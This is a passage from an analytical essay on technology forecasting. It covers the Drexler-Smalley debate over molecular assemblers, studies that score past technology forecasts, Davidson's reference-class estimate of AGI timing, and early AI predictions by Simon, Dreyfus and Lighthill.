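Doubling the stiffness from 10 to 20 makes an error about 240,000 times rarer. An engineer who can show that a design has stiffness to spare does not need to know the exact stiffness. Inspection also reduces errors. Drexler noted that the final error rate is roughly the rate of mistakes multiplied by the share that inspection misses. If a machine misplaces one atom in 10,000 and inspection misses one mistake in 10,000, one atom in 100 million ends up wrong. That is about one mistake in a cube 0.1 micrometres across, the space Drexler allowed for a single element of a molecular computer.

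These calculations show that heat alone does not rule out positioning molecules, but they don't establish that the molecules will react as intended once in position. The method protects against pessimistic values of the quantities in the calculation, but not against a problem the engineer left out.

Drexler compared his work to studies of spaceflight before Sputnik and calculations of chain reactions before the Manhattan Project. The spaceflight comparison is more flattering, because Tsiolkovsky could combine a correct equation with known properties of hydrogen and oxygen. Szilard's chain-reaction patent had sound general principles but mostly described a device that would not have worked.

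### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules. He became interested in nanotechnology after reading *Engines of Creation*, but in September 2001 he attacked the book's central idea in a Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. In the subtitle, he wrote that nanobots would "never" arrive.

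Finney (2001) typed out the main passages of Smalley's argument for a mailing list. A chemical bond depends on all the atoms nearby, so Smalley argued that a robot arm adding one atom would also have to control that atom's neighbours, with another arm for each. The reaction takes place in a region about one nanometre across, and the arms' fingers, which are themselves made of atoms, are too fat to fit there together. They are also too sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger will often not come off in the right place. Smalley concluded that self-copying mechanical robots "are simply not possible in our world".

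His argument works against a machine that has to grip every atom separately, but chemistry does not generally require this. When two molecules react, bonds to neighbouring atoms hold most of their atoms in place. An enzyme, a protein that speeds up a reaction, holds the reacting molecules in a suitable arrangement without gripping each atom.

The stickiness objection is stronger, since a tool does have to release what it carries. An illustration printed with the 2003 exchange shows one way to release it. The tool carries a fragment with an exposed carbon atom and pushes it into a strained double bond on the workpiece. A quarter turn weakens the fragment's bond to the tool, and a pull breaks what remains. This works only if the fragment's new bonds are stronger than its remaining bond to the tool. A designer can try to arrange that for a particular reaction but has to check it each time.

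### The exchange of letters

Drexler opened the exchange with a public letter accusing Smalley of attacking a straw man. Baum prints it with the three letters that followed. Drexler wrote that, like enzymes and ribosomes, his assemblers "neither have nor need" such fingers. He had always proposed positioning reactive molecules, not manipulating individual atoms.

Smalley accepted that a device like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. He then asked where the enzymes would come from, how the robot would choose the right one, and how it would notice damage. His main objection now was that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so they can't make anything that water would destroy. Living things can't make steel, copper, titanium or a crystal of silicon, so a robot that depended on enzymes could not make a laser or a computer memory. Smalley said that enzyme-like chemistry without water was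 a vast area that had "eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to describe it if that was what he had in mind.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. He had mentioned them only to show that molecules can be positioned without fingers. Conveyors would handle supply, computers would handle control, and spare parts would take over from broken ones. Groups of atoms fixed beside the reaction site would do the work that a solvent or an enzyme normally does. For suitable reactants, he expected a million steps a second. Held molecules vibrate more than a trillion times a second, so each step would allow at least a million collisions. He also pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond, some of them by depositing vapour on a surface.

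In his last letter, Smalley complained that Drexler had gone back to a "mechanical world". He argued that reacting molecules have to follow a particular path through many dimensions because the position of every atom matters, and that a robot arm controls only a few of those dimensions. Pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, he said, but usually the wrong one. Drexler had said that engineers could then change the conditions or choose another product. Smalley replied that he had seen no convincing argument that the reactions that would work made up more than "a very, very short list".

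Drexler won the argument about fingers. Smalley's article had claimed to rule out all assemblers of this kind, and his second letter dropped that claim in favour of a different argument. Smalley was also wrong that controlled synthesis needs water. Chemists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had shown in 1984 that some enzymes work in organic solvents with only a trace of water, and chemists carry out many selective reactions in other liquids. In June 2004 Drexler wrote to the magazine again to say that no scientist he knew of would endorse Smalley's claim about water (Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*), though few scientists may have felt any need to reply.

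Water did limit the protein machines in the second step of Drexler's route, as he had said in 1981. The third step was supposed to remove that limit. Smalley was therefore asking about the part of the plan that Drexler had described in the least detail. Drexler replied with a sketch: build molecular machines in solution, use them to gain some control over position, and use that control to build better machines. He also referred to *Nanosystems* and to computer studies by Ralph Merkle and others. In his letters, he did not list the reactions or say how many a factory would need.

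Smalley's "short list" was the strongest point in the exchange, and neither man settled it. A short list might be enough, because a machine that could make only stiff carbon structures would still be remarkable. But if one necessary reaction failed and had no substitute, the factory would not work. Experiments and detailed calculations on specific reactions, unlike general statements about chemistry, could have narrowed the disagreement.

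Smalley and Drexler also argued about different machines. Smalley kept returning to a self-copying robot that might spread across the world, while Drexler was defending a desktop factory. Drexler had written about the robot himself in 1986, but an argument against it is not automatically an argument against the factory.

Towards the end, Smalley took the fact that Drexler hadn't provided a working strategy as a sign that he secretly agreed the idea could not work. This confuses not knowing how to build something with knowing that nobody can. Drexler also argued weakly when he closed his first letter with Smalley's own remark that scientists who call something impossible are "probably wrong". The remark resembles Clarke's first law and is no better as evidence about assemblers.

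Both men also appealed to harmful consequences, but being right about those would not have made either man right about the chemistry. Smalley had read essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-copying robots were possible, and he accused Drexler of scaring children. Drexler warned that a country that failed to develop molecular manufacturing would in effect disarm itself.

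### What the 2006 review could and could not decide

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review. Congress requested a review of the whole federal nanotechnology programme, and the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) assesses whether molecular self-assembly could be used for manufacturing. The committee accepted that theoretical calculations about such systems were possible, but found that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions they could perform or their error rates, speed and energy efficiency. It recommended funding experiments that could connect the abstract models to real systems.

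The committee did not say that assemblers were impossible, so Smalley could not claim its support. It also did not accept that calculation had established what a nanofactory could do. Drexler had told Smalley that his analysis had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny", and The New Atlantis, an American magazine, wrote that nobody had sustained a scientific case against it. A theory gains support by surviving tests that could have refuted it, but without measured error rates for reactions of this kind, critics had little to test.

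Early in 2003, researchers at Osaka University had already used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put another into a gap, by mechanical force alone. This showed that a finger can sometimes release the atom it holds. In 2008 a team that included some of the same researchers swapped atoms between tip and surface at room temperature, and used this to write the letters "Si". In 2012 physicists in Australia made a transistor whose working part was a single phosphorus atom, which they had positioned to within a few atomic spacings. All three groups used a large instrument to work on a few atoms at a time.

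In 2013 David Leigh's group at Manchester built a molecular machine in which a ring moves along a thread, picks up three amino acids in order and joins them together. It worked in organic solvents, not water. It took about 36 hours, whereas a ribosome joins three amino acids in a fraction of a second. Each machine was about 40 billion times slower per step than the devices Drexler described, though roughly 10¹⁸ of Leigh's machines worked at once. The order of the amino acids was built into the thread, so making a different product meant building a different machine.

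Protein design has advanced much further. In November 2003, days before Drexler and Smalley's exchange appeared, David Baker's group published a designed protein with a fold unknown in nature. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for such work. Drexler's first step has therefore succeeded, and laboratories have partial examples of the second. By 2026 nobody had built a general-purpose assembler, a dry second-generation machine or a nanofactory.

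### From "if" to "then"

Philosophers and policy advisers began discussing how society should respond to molecular assemblers before it was settled whether the chemistry could work. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) argued that many of them were cheating. They would begin with an "if", such as the possibility of molecular manufacturing within 20 to 50 years, and then say that we need to prepare for global abundance and reorganise the economy, as though the possibility were no longer speculative.

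His most extreme example concerns ageing. If a treatment let people live indefinitely, we would have to ask whether withholding it was like murder. That question is legitimate, but it does not follow that someone who doubts research into such a treatment today is an accomplice to murder, because the research may never succeed.

Nordmann separates physical possibility, what the laws of nature allow, from technical possibility, what people can build. Drexler's calculations mainly concern physical possibility. Nordmann also thinks that concern about ethics is a limited resource, and that attention to incredible futures takes time away from present problems. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* gives the obvious example of a present problem, the health effects of nanoparticles that companies were already selling.

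The budget figures partly support him. According to the 2006 review published by the National Academy of Sciences, 3.7 per cent of the federal nanotechnology budget went to environmental, health and safety research that year, and another 4 per cent went to ethical, legal and social questions. Ethics therefore received about as much money as toxicology. But much of the ethical work had nothing to do with assemblers, and the other 92 per cent of the budget could have paid for more toxicology.

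The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. She argued that ethicists should choose what to study by where their attention would do the most good, not by how speculative a scenario is, and that an unlikely event can deserve attention if it would be bad enough. A ban on speculation would also leave scientists without guidance on which technologies to pursue, because someone has to imagine the results of a research programme before choosing it. Nordmann can't simply tell ethicists to set better priorities, since comparing present and future problems requires some estimate of the future ones.

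He partly answers this by accepting wild scenarios as thought experiments about what we value. He wants discussion of a proposed technology to begin with "vision assessment", a method he takes from the philosopher Armin Grunwald, which asks how credible the promises are and whether they would solve a problem that people acknowledge. Grunwald allows speculation about future technology, provided someone first makes clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. Grunwald calls such work "explorative philosophy" and separates it from applied ethics, which tells people what to do.

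An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School makes this a matter of degree, arguing that the more a writer has to guess about a technology, the more theoretical the work should stay. This is sensible advice for drafting detailed rules for nanofactories, but it is too strict as a general principle. Szilard, for example, had to guess whether fission released neutrons, and the right recommendation was still a practical one, to run the experiment.

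In the NanoFutures project at Arizona State University, Cynthia Selin, who studies how people think about the future, worked on how to judge which visions are credible. The project used only plausible scenarios and asked a range of people to discuss them. She found that this raised awkward questions about how to establish plausibility and whose opinion should count. Chemists, investors and members of the public may each call a scenario plausible for different reasons. In Drexler's case, the groups that had to agree on what "nanotechnology" meant were also competing for money and public trust. A government could learn from their agreement which futures people took seriously, but not whether a particular reaction would work.

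### Testing Nordmann's argument

One of Nordmann's examples can now be checked. Participants at a workshop had noted that paralysed patients with brain implants could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, in 2006. They thought that, at a similar rate of progress, communication might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann saw no trend leading from these rates to natural speech, because nobody knew how to find a thought in the brain.

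In 2023 two American teams reported implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. The workshop's predicted date was too early, but Nordmann was wrong about the trend. The implants decode the brain signals that would normally move the mouth and throat, a mechanism he overlooked, though he was right to rule out devices that find thoughts.

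Nordmann's comparison with climate change is more useful. People who wanted action on global warming first had to show that the trend was real, and their case didn't depend on an unknown breakthrough. He complains that Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord reverse this burden of proof by asking opponents of human enhancement to show that they are not merely biased in favour of the present. He finds the same reversal in a 2006 essay where Bostrom says that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption" that could be false. Nordmann reads this as a claim that we should take seriously whatever we can't rule out.

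That inference would be bad, since we can't rule out most of what anyone imagines. But Bostrom's remark can also be read as making a sound point, that predicting a technology won't exist by 2050 requires as much evidence as predicting that it will.

What each side has to show therefore depends on what it claims. Smalley said "never", so he had to identify a general obstacle, and his arguments about fingers and water did not establish one. Drexler wanted a coordinated engineering programme, so he had to show a route, including the reactions for its weakest step. It would be unfair to expect critics to refute a machine whose designer has not specified its chemistry. Someone who asks only for a precaution has less to prove, but still needs a reason to consider their scenario more likely than an arbitrary story, and an estimate of what the precaution would cost.

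Studying the consequences of a possible technology can wait if people will see the technology coming early enough to prepare. Physicists had about six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the first bomb test, so a precaution that took ten years would have had to begin before the discovery to be ready in time. A nanofactory would probably give more warning. Researchers would first have to demonstrate dependable positioned reactions, then a machine that could perform many of them, and then one that could make parts for another. A government could reasonably have put off studying the economics of abundance until one of those appeared, while funding a review and some experiments immediately. That judgement depends on Drexler's route being roughly right, so a good description of the route is useful to sceptics too.

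### The four questions

No known law of physics forbids molecular assemblers. Smalley's argument rules out a machine that grips every atom, but nobody has produced a similar argument against all machines that position molecules.

Ribosomes and enzymes show that molecular machines can do precise chemistry, but not that a dry machine can build diamond or metal parts. Similarly, the flight of a condor did not show that a 750-pound aeroplane could fly.

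Engineers can now design proteins, which is the first step on a route to molecular assemblers. They still lack protein machines that can perform a wide range of reactions at chosen positions, and a set of reactions that would let those machines build a second generation of rigid machines.

Progress is hardest to judge because the field has no agreed measure of it. Researchers could count the different reactions a machine can perform by position alone and report the speed and error rate of each. The count would also show whether Smalley's list of such reactions is as short as he thought.

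## How lists of technology forecasts have scored

A case study can show why one forecast failed, but not how often similar forecasts fail. The aeroplane and atomic energy are also unusual cases, because people remember them partly for how wrong eminent scientists were. Judging how reliable experts' dismissals are requires counting the correct ones as well.

### Twenty anecdotes

Suppose inventors propose 1,000 technologies, of which 50 are achievable. Experts dismiss 40 per cent of the achievable ones and 95 per cent of the others, which gives roughly these numbers:

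| | Achievable | Not achievable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts dismiss | 20 | 902 | 922 |
| Experts accept | 30 | 48 | 78 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The experts were wrong about 20 of the 922 technologies they dismissed, or about 2 per cent. A reader who saw only those 20 dismissals might think the experts were hopeless. Nobody collects the 902 correct ones, because nothing happened afterwards to make them worth retelling.

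These experts are not especially good, since they reject two out of every five technologies that would work, but their opinion is still informative. A random proposal has a 5 per cent chance of being achievable. That chance falls to about 2 per cent if the experts dismiss the proposal and rises to about 38 per cent if they accept it.

The result also depends on the quality of the proposals. If 500 of the 1,000 were achievable and the experts made mistakes at the same rates, about 30 per cent of those they dismissed would be achievable. Someone who wants to overturn a dismissal should therefore do more than cite the Wright brothers. They should show that the proposal is better than average, for instance because a working specimen exists or because its missing steps are few and clear.

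Collections of failed promises are selective too. Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that most arguments on the subject were anecdotal. Writers list a few forecasts that look prescient or a few that failed badly, depending on whether they believe in long-range forecasting.

### Quotations that nobody said

Some of the best-known anecdotes are also false. Charles Duell, the US commissioner of patents, supposedly said in 1899 that "everything that can be invented has been invented". *A Patently False Patent Myth* (Samuel Sass, 1989) traced the quotation to a 1981 book about mistakes, by Chris Morgan and David Langford, who gave no source. A 1984 collection copied it from their book, and an American company printed it in magazine advertisements the following year.

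In his actual report for 1899, Duell showed the number of patents growing from 435 in 1837 to 25,527 and asked Congress to improve the patent system. In 1902 he said that the new century's inventions would make all earlier ones look "totally insignificant", according to *Everything that can be invented has been invented*, a web page on the history of the phrase. An earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, did write in 1843 that the pace of progress seemed to "presage" a time when human improvement must end. Sass thinks this was a flourish, because Ellsworth went on to list areas where he expected more patents. Garson O'Toole (2023), in *Anecdote Origin*, reports that many researchers have investigated the story and found no significant evidence for it.

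Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. According to IBM, as Fred Shapiro reports in *Our Daily Bleg*, people garbled a remark from 1953. Watson told stockholders that IBM had shown the plans for one machine, the 701, to some 20 companies, expecting five orders, and had come home with 18. The earliest record Shapiro, who edits the *Yale Book of Quotations*, could find of the 1943 version is from 1981, in the same book that launched the Duell quotation. Watson's 1953 remark does describe a forecasting error, but only about orders for one model on one sales trip.

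### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

A fairer test uses a list written before the outcomes were clear. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

Richard Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight people with experience in industry and universities to score the list. Each judge rated every forecast on a five-point scale:

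1. "Bingo", a remarkable prediction that came true
2. "Okay", a good prediction that came true
3. "Not Yet", something that might still happen
4. "Oops", simply wrong
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that about 45 per cent passed. The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. They gave the worst ratings to human hibernation, cheap defence against ballistic missiles, and mining and excavation with nuclear explosives.

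Albright also divided the forecasts into nine fields. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communications were correct, compared with 50 per cent or less in every other field. He suggested that by 1967 computers were already getting steadily more capable and cheaper. Falling costs let more people experiment, which helped to keep the trend going. This may explain why a rising measure of progress was a poor guide to fusion, where each new machine cost more than the last.

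Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that some responsible opinion saw "a great likelihood" of success for each innovation, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95 per cent of cases. Muehlhauser considered whether "a great likelihood" might have meant a chance of something like 65 to 90 per cent, but he was inclined to reject this because they also gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. They would bet on those at even odds, give or take a factor of five, which means chances of about 17 to 83 per cent. Everything on the main list should therefore have had a chance above 83 per cent, but fewer than half of the forecasts came true. By comparison, untrained people in experiments who say they are 90 per cent sure of an answer to a fairly hard general-knowledge question are right 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

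They have some excuse, because they said they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, although their book contains hundreds of statements that read like predictions.

The 45 per cent figure is rough. If four judges say "Bingo" and four say "Not Yet", the average is exactly 2 and the forecast counts as accurate, even though half the panel thinks it hasn't happened. The judges agreed well on satellite broadcasts, but much less on "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which is a vague forecast. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought each innovation was, so it is hard to say how much credit Kahn and Wiener deserve for predicting that businesses would use computers.

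The scoring also combines two questions, whether people could build something and whether they wanted it. By 1962, American engineers had already used a nuclear explosive to blast a crater about 100 metres deep in the Nevada desert. Fallout and public opposition kept nuclear excavation from spreading, so that forecast was wrong about what people would accept. A low hit rate is therefore weaker evidence of technical impossibility than it seems.

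### Whether and when

Two later studies reached very different results. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) scored forecasts that gave a date, counting each as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 would succeed if the event came between 2007 and 2013, and one for 2020 if it came between 2014 and 2026. About 38 or 39 per cent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of those for eleven years or more did, even though the rule allowed them a larger error.

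*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reported an average accuracy of 76 per cent for 81 forecasts. The forecasts came from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, and nearly all were for 2020. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army scored them from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true", with between four and ten scientists assessing each forecast.

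The main reason for the gap is that Kott and Perconti asked whether a technology would exist by a certain year, while Fye and colleagues asked whether it would arrive close to a certain year. Kott and Perconti gave a forecast for 2020 full marks if the system appeared in 2005. They counted a technology as existing if there was one tested prototype anywhere in the world, or a product on sale or in experimental use.

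The two sets of forecasts also differed in subject and selection, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the scoring rule. But Fye and colleagues found a similar pattern within their own data. Forecasts based on expert judgement most often came true eventually, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, gave the most accurate dates. Bhabha's 1955 forecast of fusion power, for example, has already missed its date but could still come true.

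They also found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too early as too late. *Futurism's Track Record*, an essay based on impressions from reading many old predictions, says that futurists are often too optimistic about dates but much better than other educated people at judging what will become feasible. A count is better evidence about dates than an impression, because late technologies such as fusion are easier to remember than those that arrived early.

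Kott and Perconti confirmed Albright's finding about computing. The 38 forecasts on sensing, cyber warfare and command systems scored 87 per cent on average, while the 43 on weapons, vehicles and protection scored 65 per cent. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. Forecasts about weapons that fire directly at a visible target scored lowest, at 50 per cent.

The 81 forecasts are not all independent. One source predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft and another predicted that no aircraft or ground vehicle would have one, so they could not both be right. The paper also reports that 89 per cent of the forecasts pointed to a promising area where research had advanced and was still under way. By this more flattering measure, Bhabha's forecast would already count as a success.

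One of the five sources was a novel, Ralph Peters's *The War in 2020* (1991), which supplied 12 of the statements. Kott and Perconti did not publish a separate score for it, but they call some of its technologies uncannily accurate and suggest the reason is that Peters was an Army intelligence officer. If so, the predictions came from his professional knowledge, and he could have made them just as well in a report.

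The historian George Wise also scored much older forecasts in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976). He checked predictions that Americans made over those fifty years and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Specialists in a subject did no better than other people, and predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Predictions about the effects of a technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

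| Forecasts | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wise: Americans, 1890–1940 | It had happened or was happening by 1976 | Under 50% |
| Albright: Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | Average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues: up to 10 years ahead | Close to the predicted year | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues: 11 years or more ahead | Close to the predicted year | 14% |
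| Kott and Perconti: military, for 2020 | The system exists by then | 76% (average score) |

None of these studies counts the technologies that forecasters failed to foresee. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps their most serious limitation, since a country that fails to foresee an important weapon may learn about it from an enemy. A forecaster could score 100 per cent by predicting only developments that were almost certain, and still fail to foresee the most important ones.

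### What a track record can show

For a 2019 review, Muehlhauser looked for a good study of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and did not find one. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a computer that could beat people at chess would count. The forecast failed unless it does, in which case the forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion.

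Most forecasters also did not say how sure they were. Someone who is right half the time has done badly if they claimed to be 90 per cent sure, but well if they claimed 50 per cent. Few forecasters had much reason to try hard, because even the most famous forecasting projects seem to have had no plan to check their results.

The hardest problem is working out what score a forecaster with no skill would get. The psychologist Philip Tetlock solved this for political forecasts by asking questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same. A random guess is right a third of the time, so he could measure how much better the experts did. This is rarely possible with old technology forecasts. Fye and colleagues compared the forecasts they studied with random guesses and concluded that the long-term ones did worse, but Muehlhauser was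 not convinced by their definition of a random guess.

Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up from one of the same researchers. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) set out to check at least 400 forecasts. Muehlhauser found the results hard to learn from, for some of the same reasons.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, reached a milder verdict in 2022 on his blog, Cold Takes. He looked at scores for predictions that three science fiction writers had made at least 30 years ahead, and often 50 or more. Isaac Asimov got about half right, including some far from obvious ones. Arthur C. Clarke did about as well, though his correct predictions were less impressive, and Robert Heinlein got about 35 per cent right. Karnofsky called this record "fine". He said the comparison with AI forecasts was in many ways unfair, because he thought the writers had put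 much less work into their predictions.

The programmer Dan Luu disagreed and argued that futurists have quite a bad record. He took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so he could not choose people whose results suited his argument, although people may get onto such a list because of a few memorable hits. The two reviews scored different people by different standards, so they don't show whether futurists in general do well or badly.

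Asimov's hit rate is an average over many kinds of prediction, and AGI may be easier or harder than most of them. Even a perfect record would therefore need to be applied to AGI with care.

### Davidson's reference-class method

Another approach is to ask how often projects of a certain kind succeed, rather than how often forecasters are right. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy did this for AGI in his 2021 *Report on Semi-informative Priors*. He estimated the starting probability someone should give AGI if they knew how long researchers had been trying to build it, but nothing about what AI systems could do.

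The traditional tool for this is Laplace's rule of succession. After n failures and no successes, it gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance. For the first year of AI research, when n is 0, that would be 50 per cent, which is far too high for such an ambitious goal. Davidson let the first-year chance, f, be any number that seems reasonable for projects of this kind. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is then

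1/(n + 1/f)

To find the chance of success within k further years, multiply together the chances of failing in each of them and subtract the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

k/(n + 1/f + k − 1)

Davidson counted from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, so n was about 65. With f at 1/300, the chance of AGI within 16 years, by 2036, is 16/(65 + 300 + 16 − 1) = 16/380, or about 4 per cent.

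The 65 years of failure make little difference to this. They reduce the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 365. Someone who thought that serious attempts began only in 2000, with n at 21, would get almost 5 per cent. The choice of f matters much more:

| First-year chance, f | Chance of AGI within 16 years |
|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% |
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 19.5% |

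Davidson chose f by looking at several reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a serious research field was trying to build, developments that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. He thought values between 1/1,000 and 1/100 were reasonable. But someone has to decide what belongs in each class, and the earlier cases show how much that decision can matter.

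Aeroplanes took 16 years from Langley's first experiments to the Wrights' flight, and the chain reaction took 9 years from Szilard's idea to the Chicago reactor. By 2021 people had been trying for 66 years to meet Lawson's conditions for fusion power, and Drexler's route to assemblers was 40 years old. That makes two successes in 131 years, or about one every 65 years. With f at 1/65, the formula gives AGI an 11 per cent chance by 2036. Leaving out fusion and assemblers raises the chance to 17 per cent, and leaving out aeroplanes and the chain reaction lowers it to zero. These estimates are not very reliable, because all four cases are famous and nobody picked them at random.

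Albright found that forecasts about computing did well, which suggests a more favourable reference class for AGI, since it would be a computing technology. But those forecasts mostly extended a trend towards uses that people already understood. Clarke's failed forecast of ultra-intelligent machines by 2001 was also about computers.

The method deliberately leaves out all evidence about how close AI systems have come to AGI. In its simplest form, it also treats every year alike, although many more researchers were working on AI in 2020 than in 1960, with far more computing power. Davidson therefore tried other versions that count research effort or computing power instead of years, and these gave higher probabilities.

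By the end of 2025, n was 70 and 11 years remained until 2036, so the simple version gives a chance of AGI by 2036 of 11/380, or about 3 per cent. The estimate fell over those five years even though AI improved enormously, because the formula takes no account of progress short of AGI. Davidson meant it as a starting point for people to adjust with other evidence, and by 2026 there is a great deal of such evidence.

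### Recent forecasts about AI

Few of the many recent predictions about AGI have come due. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field has no resolved forecasts to check its methods against. Language models drafted most of their report, which the research organisation RAND published after human fact-checking.

Experts' answers have been unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that when a large survey of AI researchers was repeated a year later, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task had moved 13 years closer. Small changes in the question's wording can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Forecasts that shift this much are weak evidence about the exact year.

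Some forecasts about nearer events can already be checked, and they have both underestimated and overestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of AI experts, said in 2026 that its median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress, based on recent results on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems. In 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. When the project graded the scenario in 2026, it concluded that progress had been slower than predicted.

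These findings are compatible, since progress can be faster than the typical expert expected and slower than an unusually fast scenario. They also concern different things, because the institute compared its experts' forecasts with test scores, while *AI 2027* describes what AI systems would do in companies and laboratories. The experts' underestimates are a reason to expect higher test scores, but moving a date for AGI by the same amount requires further evidence.

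## AI abilities that were declared out of reach

AI's best-known failed forecast came within ten years of the Dartmouth workshop. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of the field, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People who doubt AGI like to cite this prediction of AGI by 1985, while people who expect AGI prefer to cite critics who said that computers would never do some task that computers now do.

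### Promises with dates

Simon had some reason for optimism. He, Allen Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of the 52 theorems in one chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. In 1958 Simon and Newell wrote that machines could already think, learn and create, and would soon handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Both forecasts came true almost thirty years late, when a program settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996 and Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997.

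Simon forecast that machines would be able to do "any work" a person can do by 1985, but in that year no program could reliably find a chair in a photograph. He had extrapolated from logic and games, where the programmer can supply every rule in advance, to jobs whose rules nobody can list.

Driverless cars have a similar history. In April 2019 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors to expect more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. He reasoned that the cars Tesla was selling already had the necessary hardware, so only the software had to improve. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in June 2025, with a small fleet in Austin and an employee in each car to monitor it. Waymo had offered driverless rides to the public in Phoenix since October 2020, and by spring 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week in several cities. So cars could drive themselves by Musk's date,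 but only in places that Waymo had carefully prepared for.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections. Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that such networks would outperform radiologists within five years, because they could learn from far more scans than any doctor sees, though he said it might take ten. Networks did learn to spot particular diseases in test images about as well as specialists. But in 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, according to an article by Deena Mousa in the magazine Works in Progress. A study in Vancouver had found that radiologists spend only about 36 per cent of their time interpreting images.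 Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of scans.

### Dreyfus and the alchemists

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), attacked forecasts like Simon's in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation. He argued that AI researchers were repeating the alchemists' mistake of treating a few early successes as a sign that the goal was near. He wrote that by that standard, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the Moon.

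Dreyfus thought that people solve problems in ways that a digital computer cannot copy. A good chess player notices a promising part of the board before working through moves one at a time, whereas a program has to work through moves from the start. People also tolerate ambiguity and sense which details matter without checking them all. He concluded that computers could do well at simple games and formal proofs but could not translate ordinary language or recognise distorted patterns.

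He was right about the programs of his day. In 1966 a committee advising the US government found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Simon's methods never spread from logic puzzles to everyday work. Researchers spent much of the next twenty years trying to write down common sense as rules, with little success.

His predictions about computers in general did worse. In 1967 a chess program by an MIT student, Richard Greenblatt, beat Dreyfus himself. Dreyfus protested that he had only described the state of computer chess and had never said a machine could not beat him. That was fair, but Deep Blue later became stronger than any human largely by working through moves, up to 200 million positions a second. Digital computers now also translate ordinary language and recognise distorted images, using networks that learned from examples. This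 supports Dreyfus's view that nobody could write down the rules, but he was wrong to conclude that computers therefore could not do such tasks.

### Lighthill's explosion

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI that it had commissioned from the applied mathematician James Lighthill. He found that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. His main explanation was the combinatorial explosion, meaning that the number of possibilities a program must search grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

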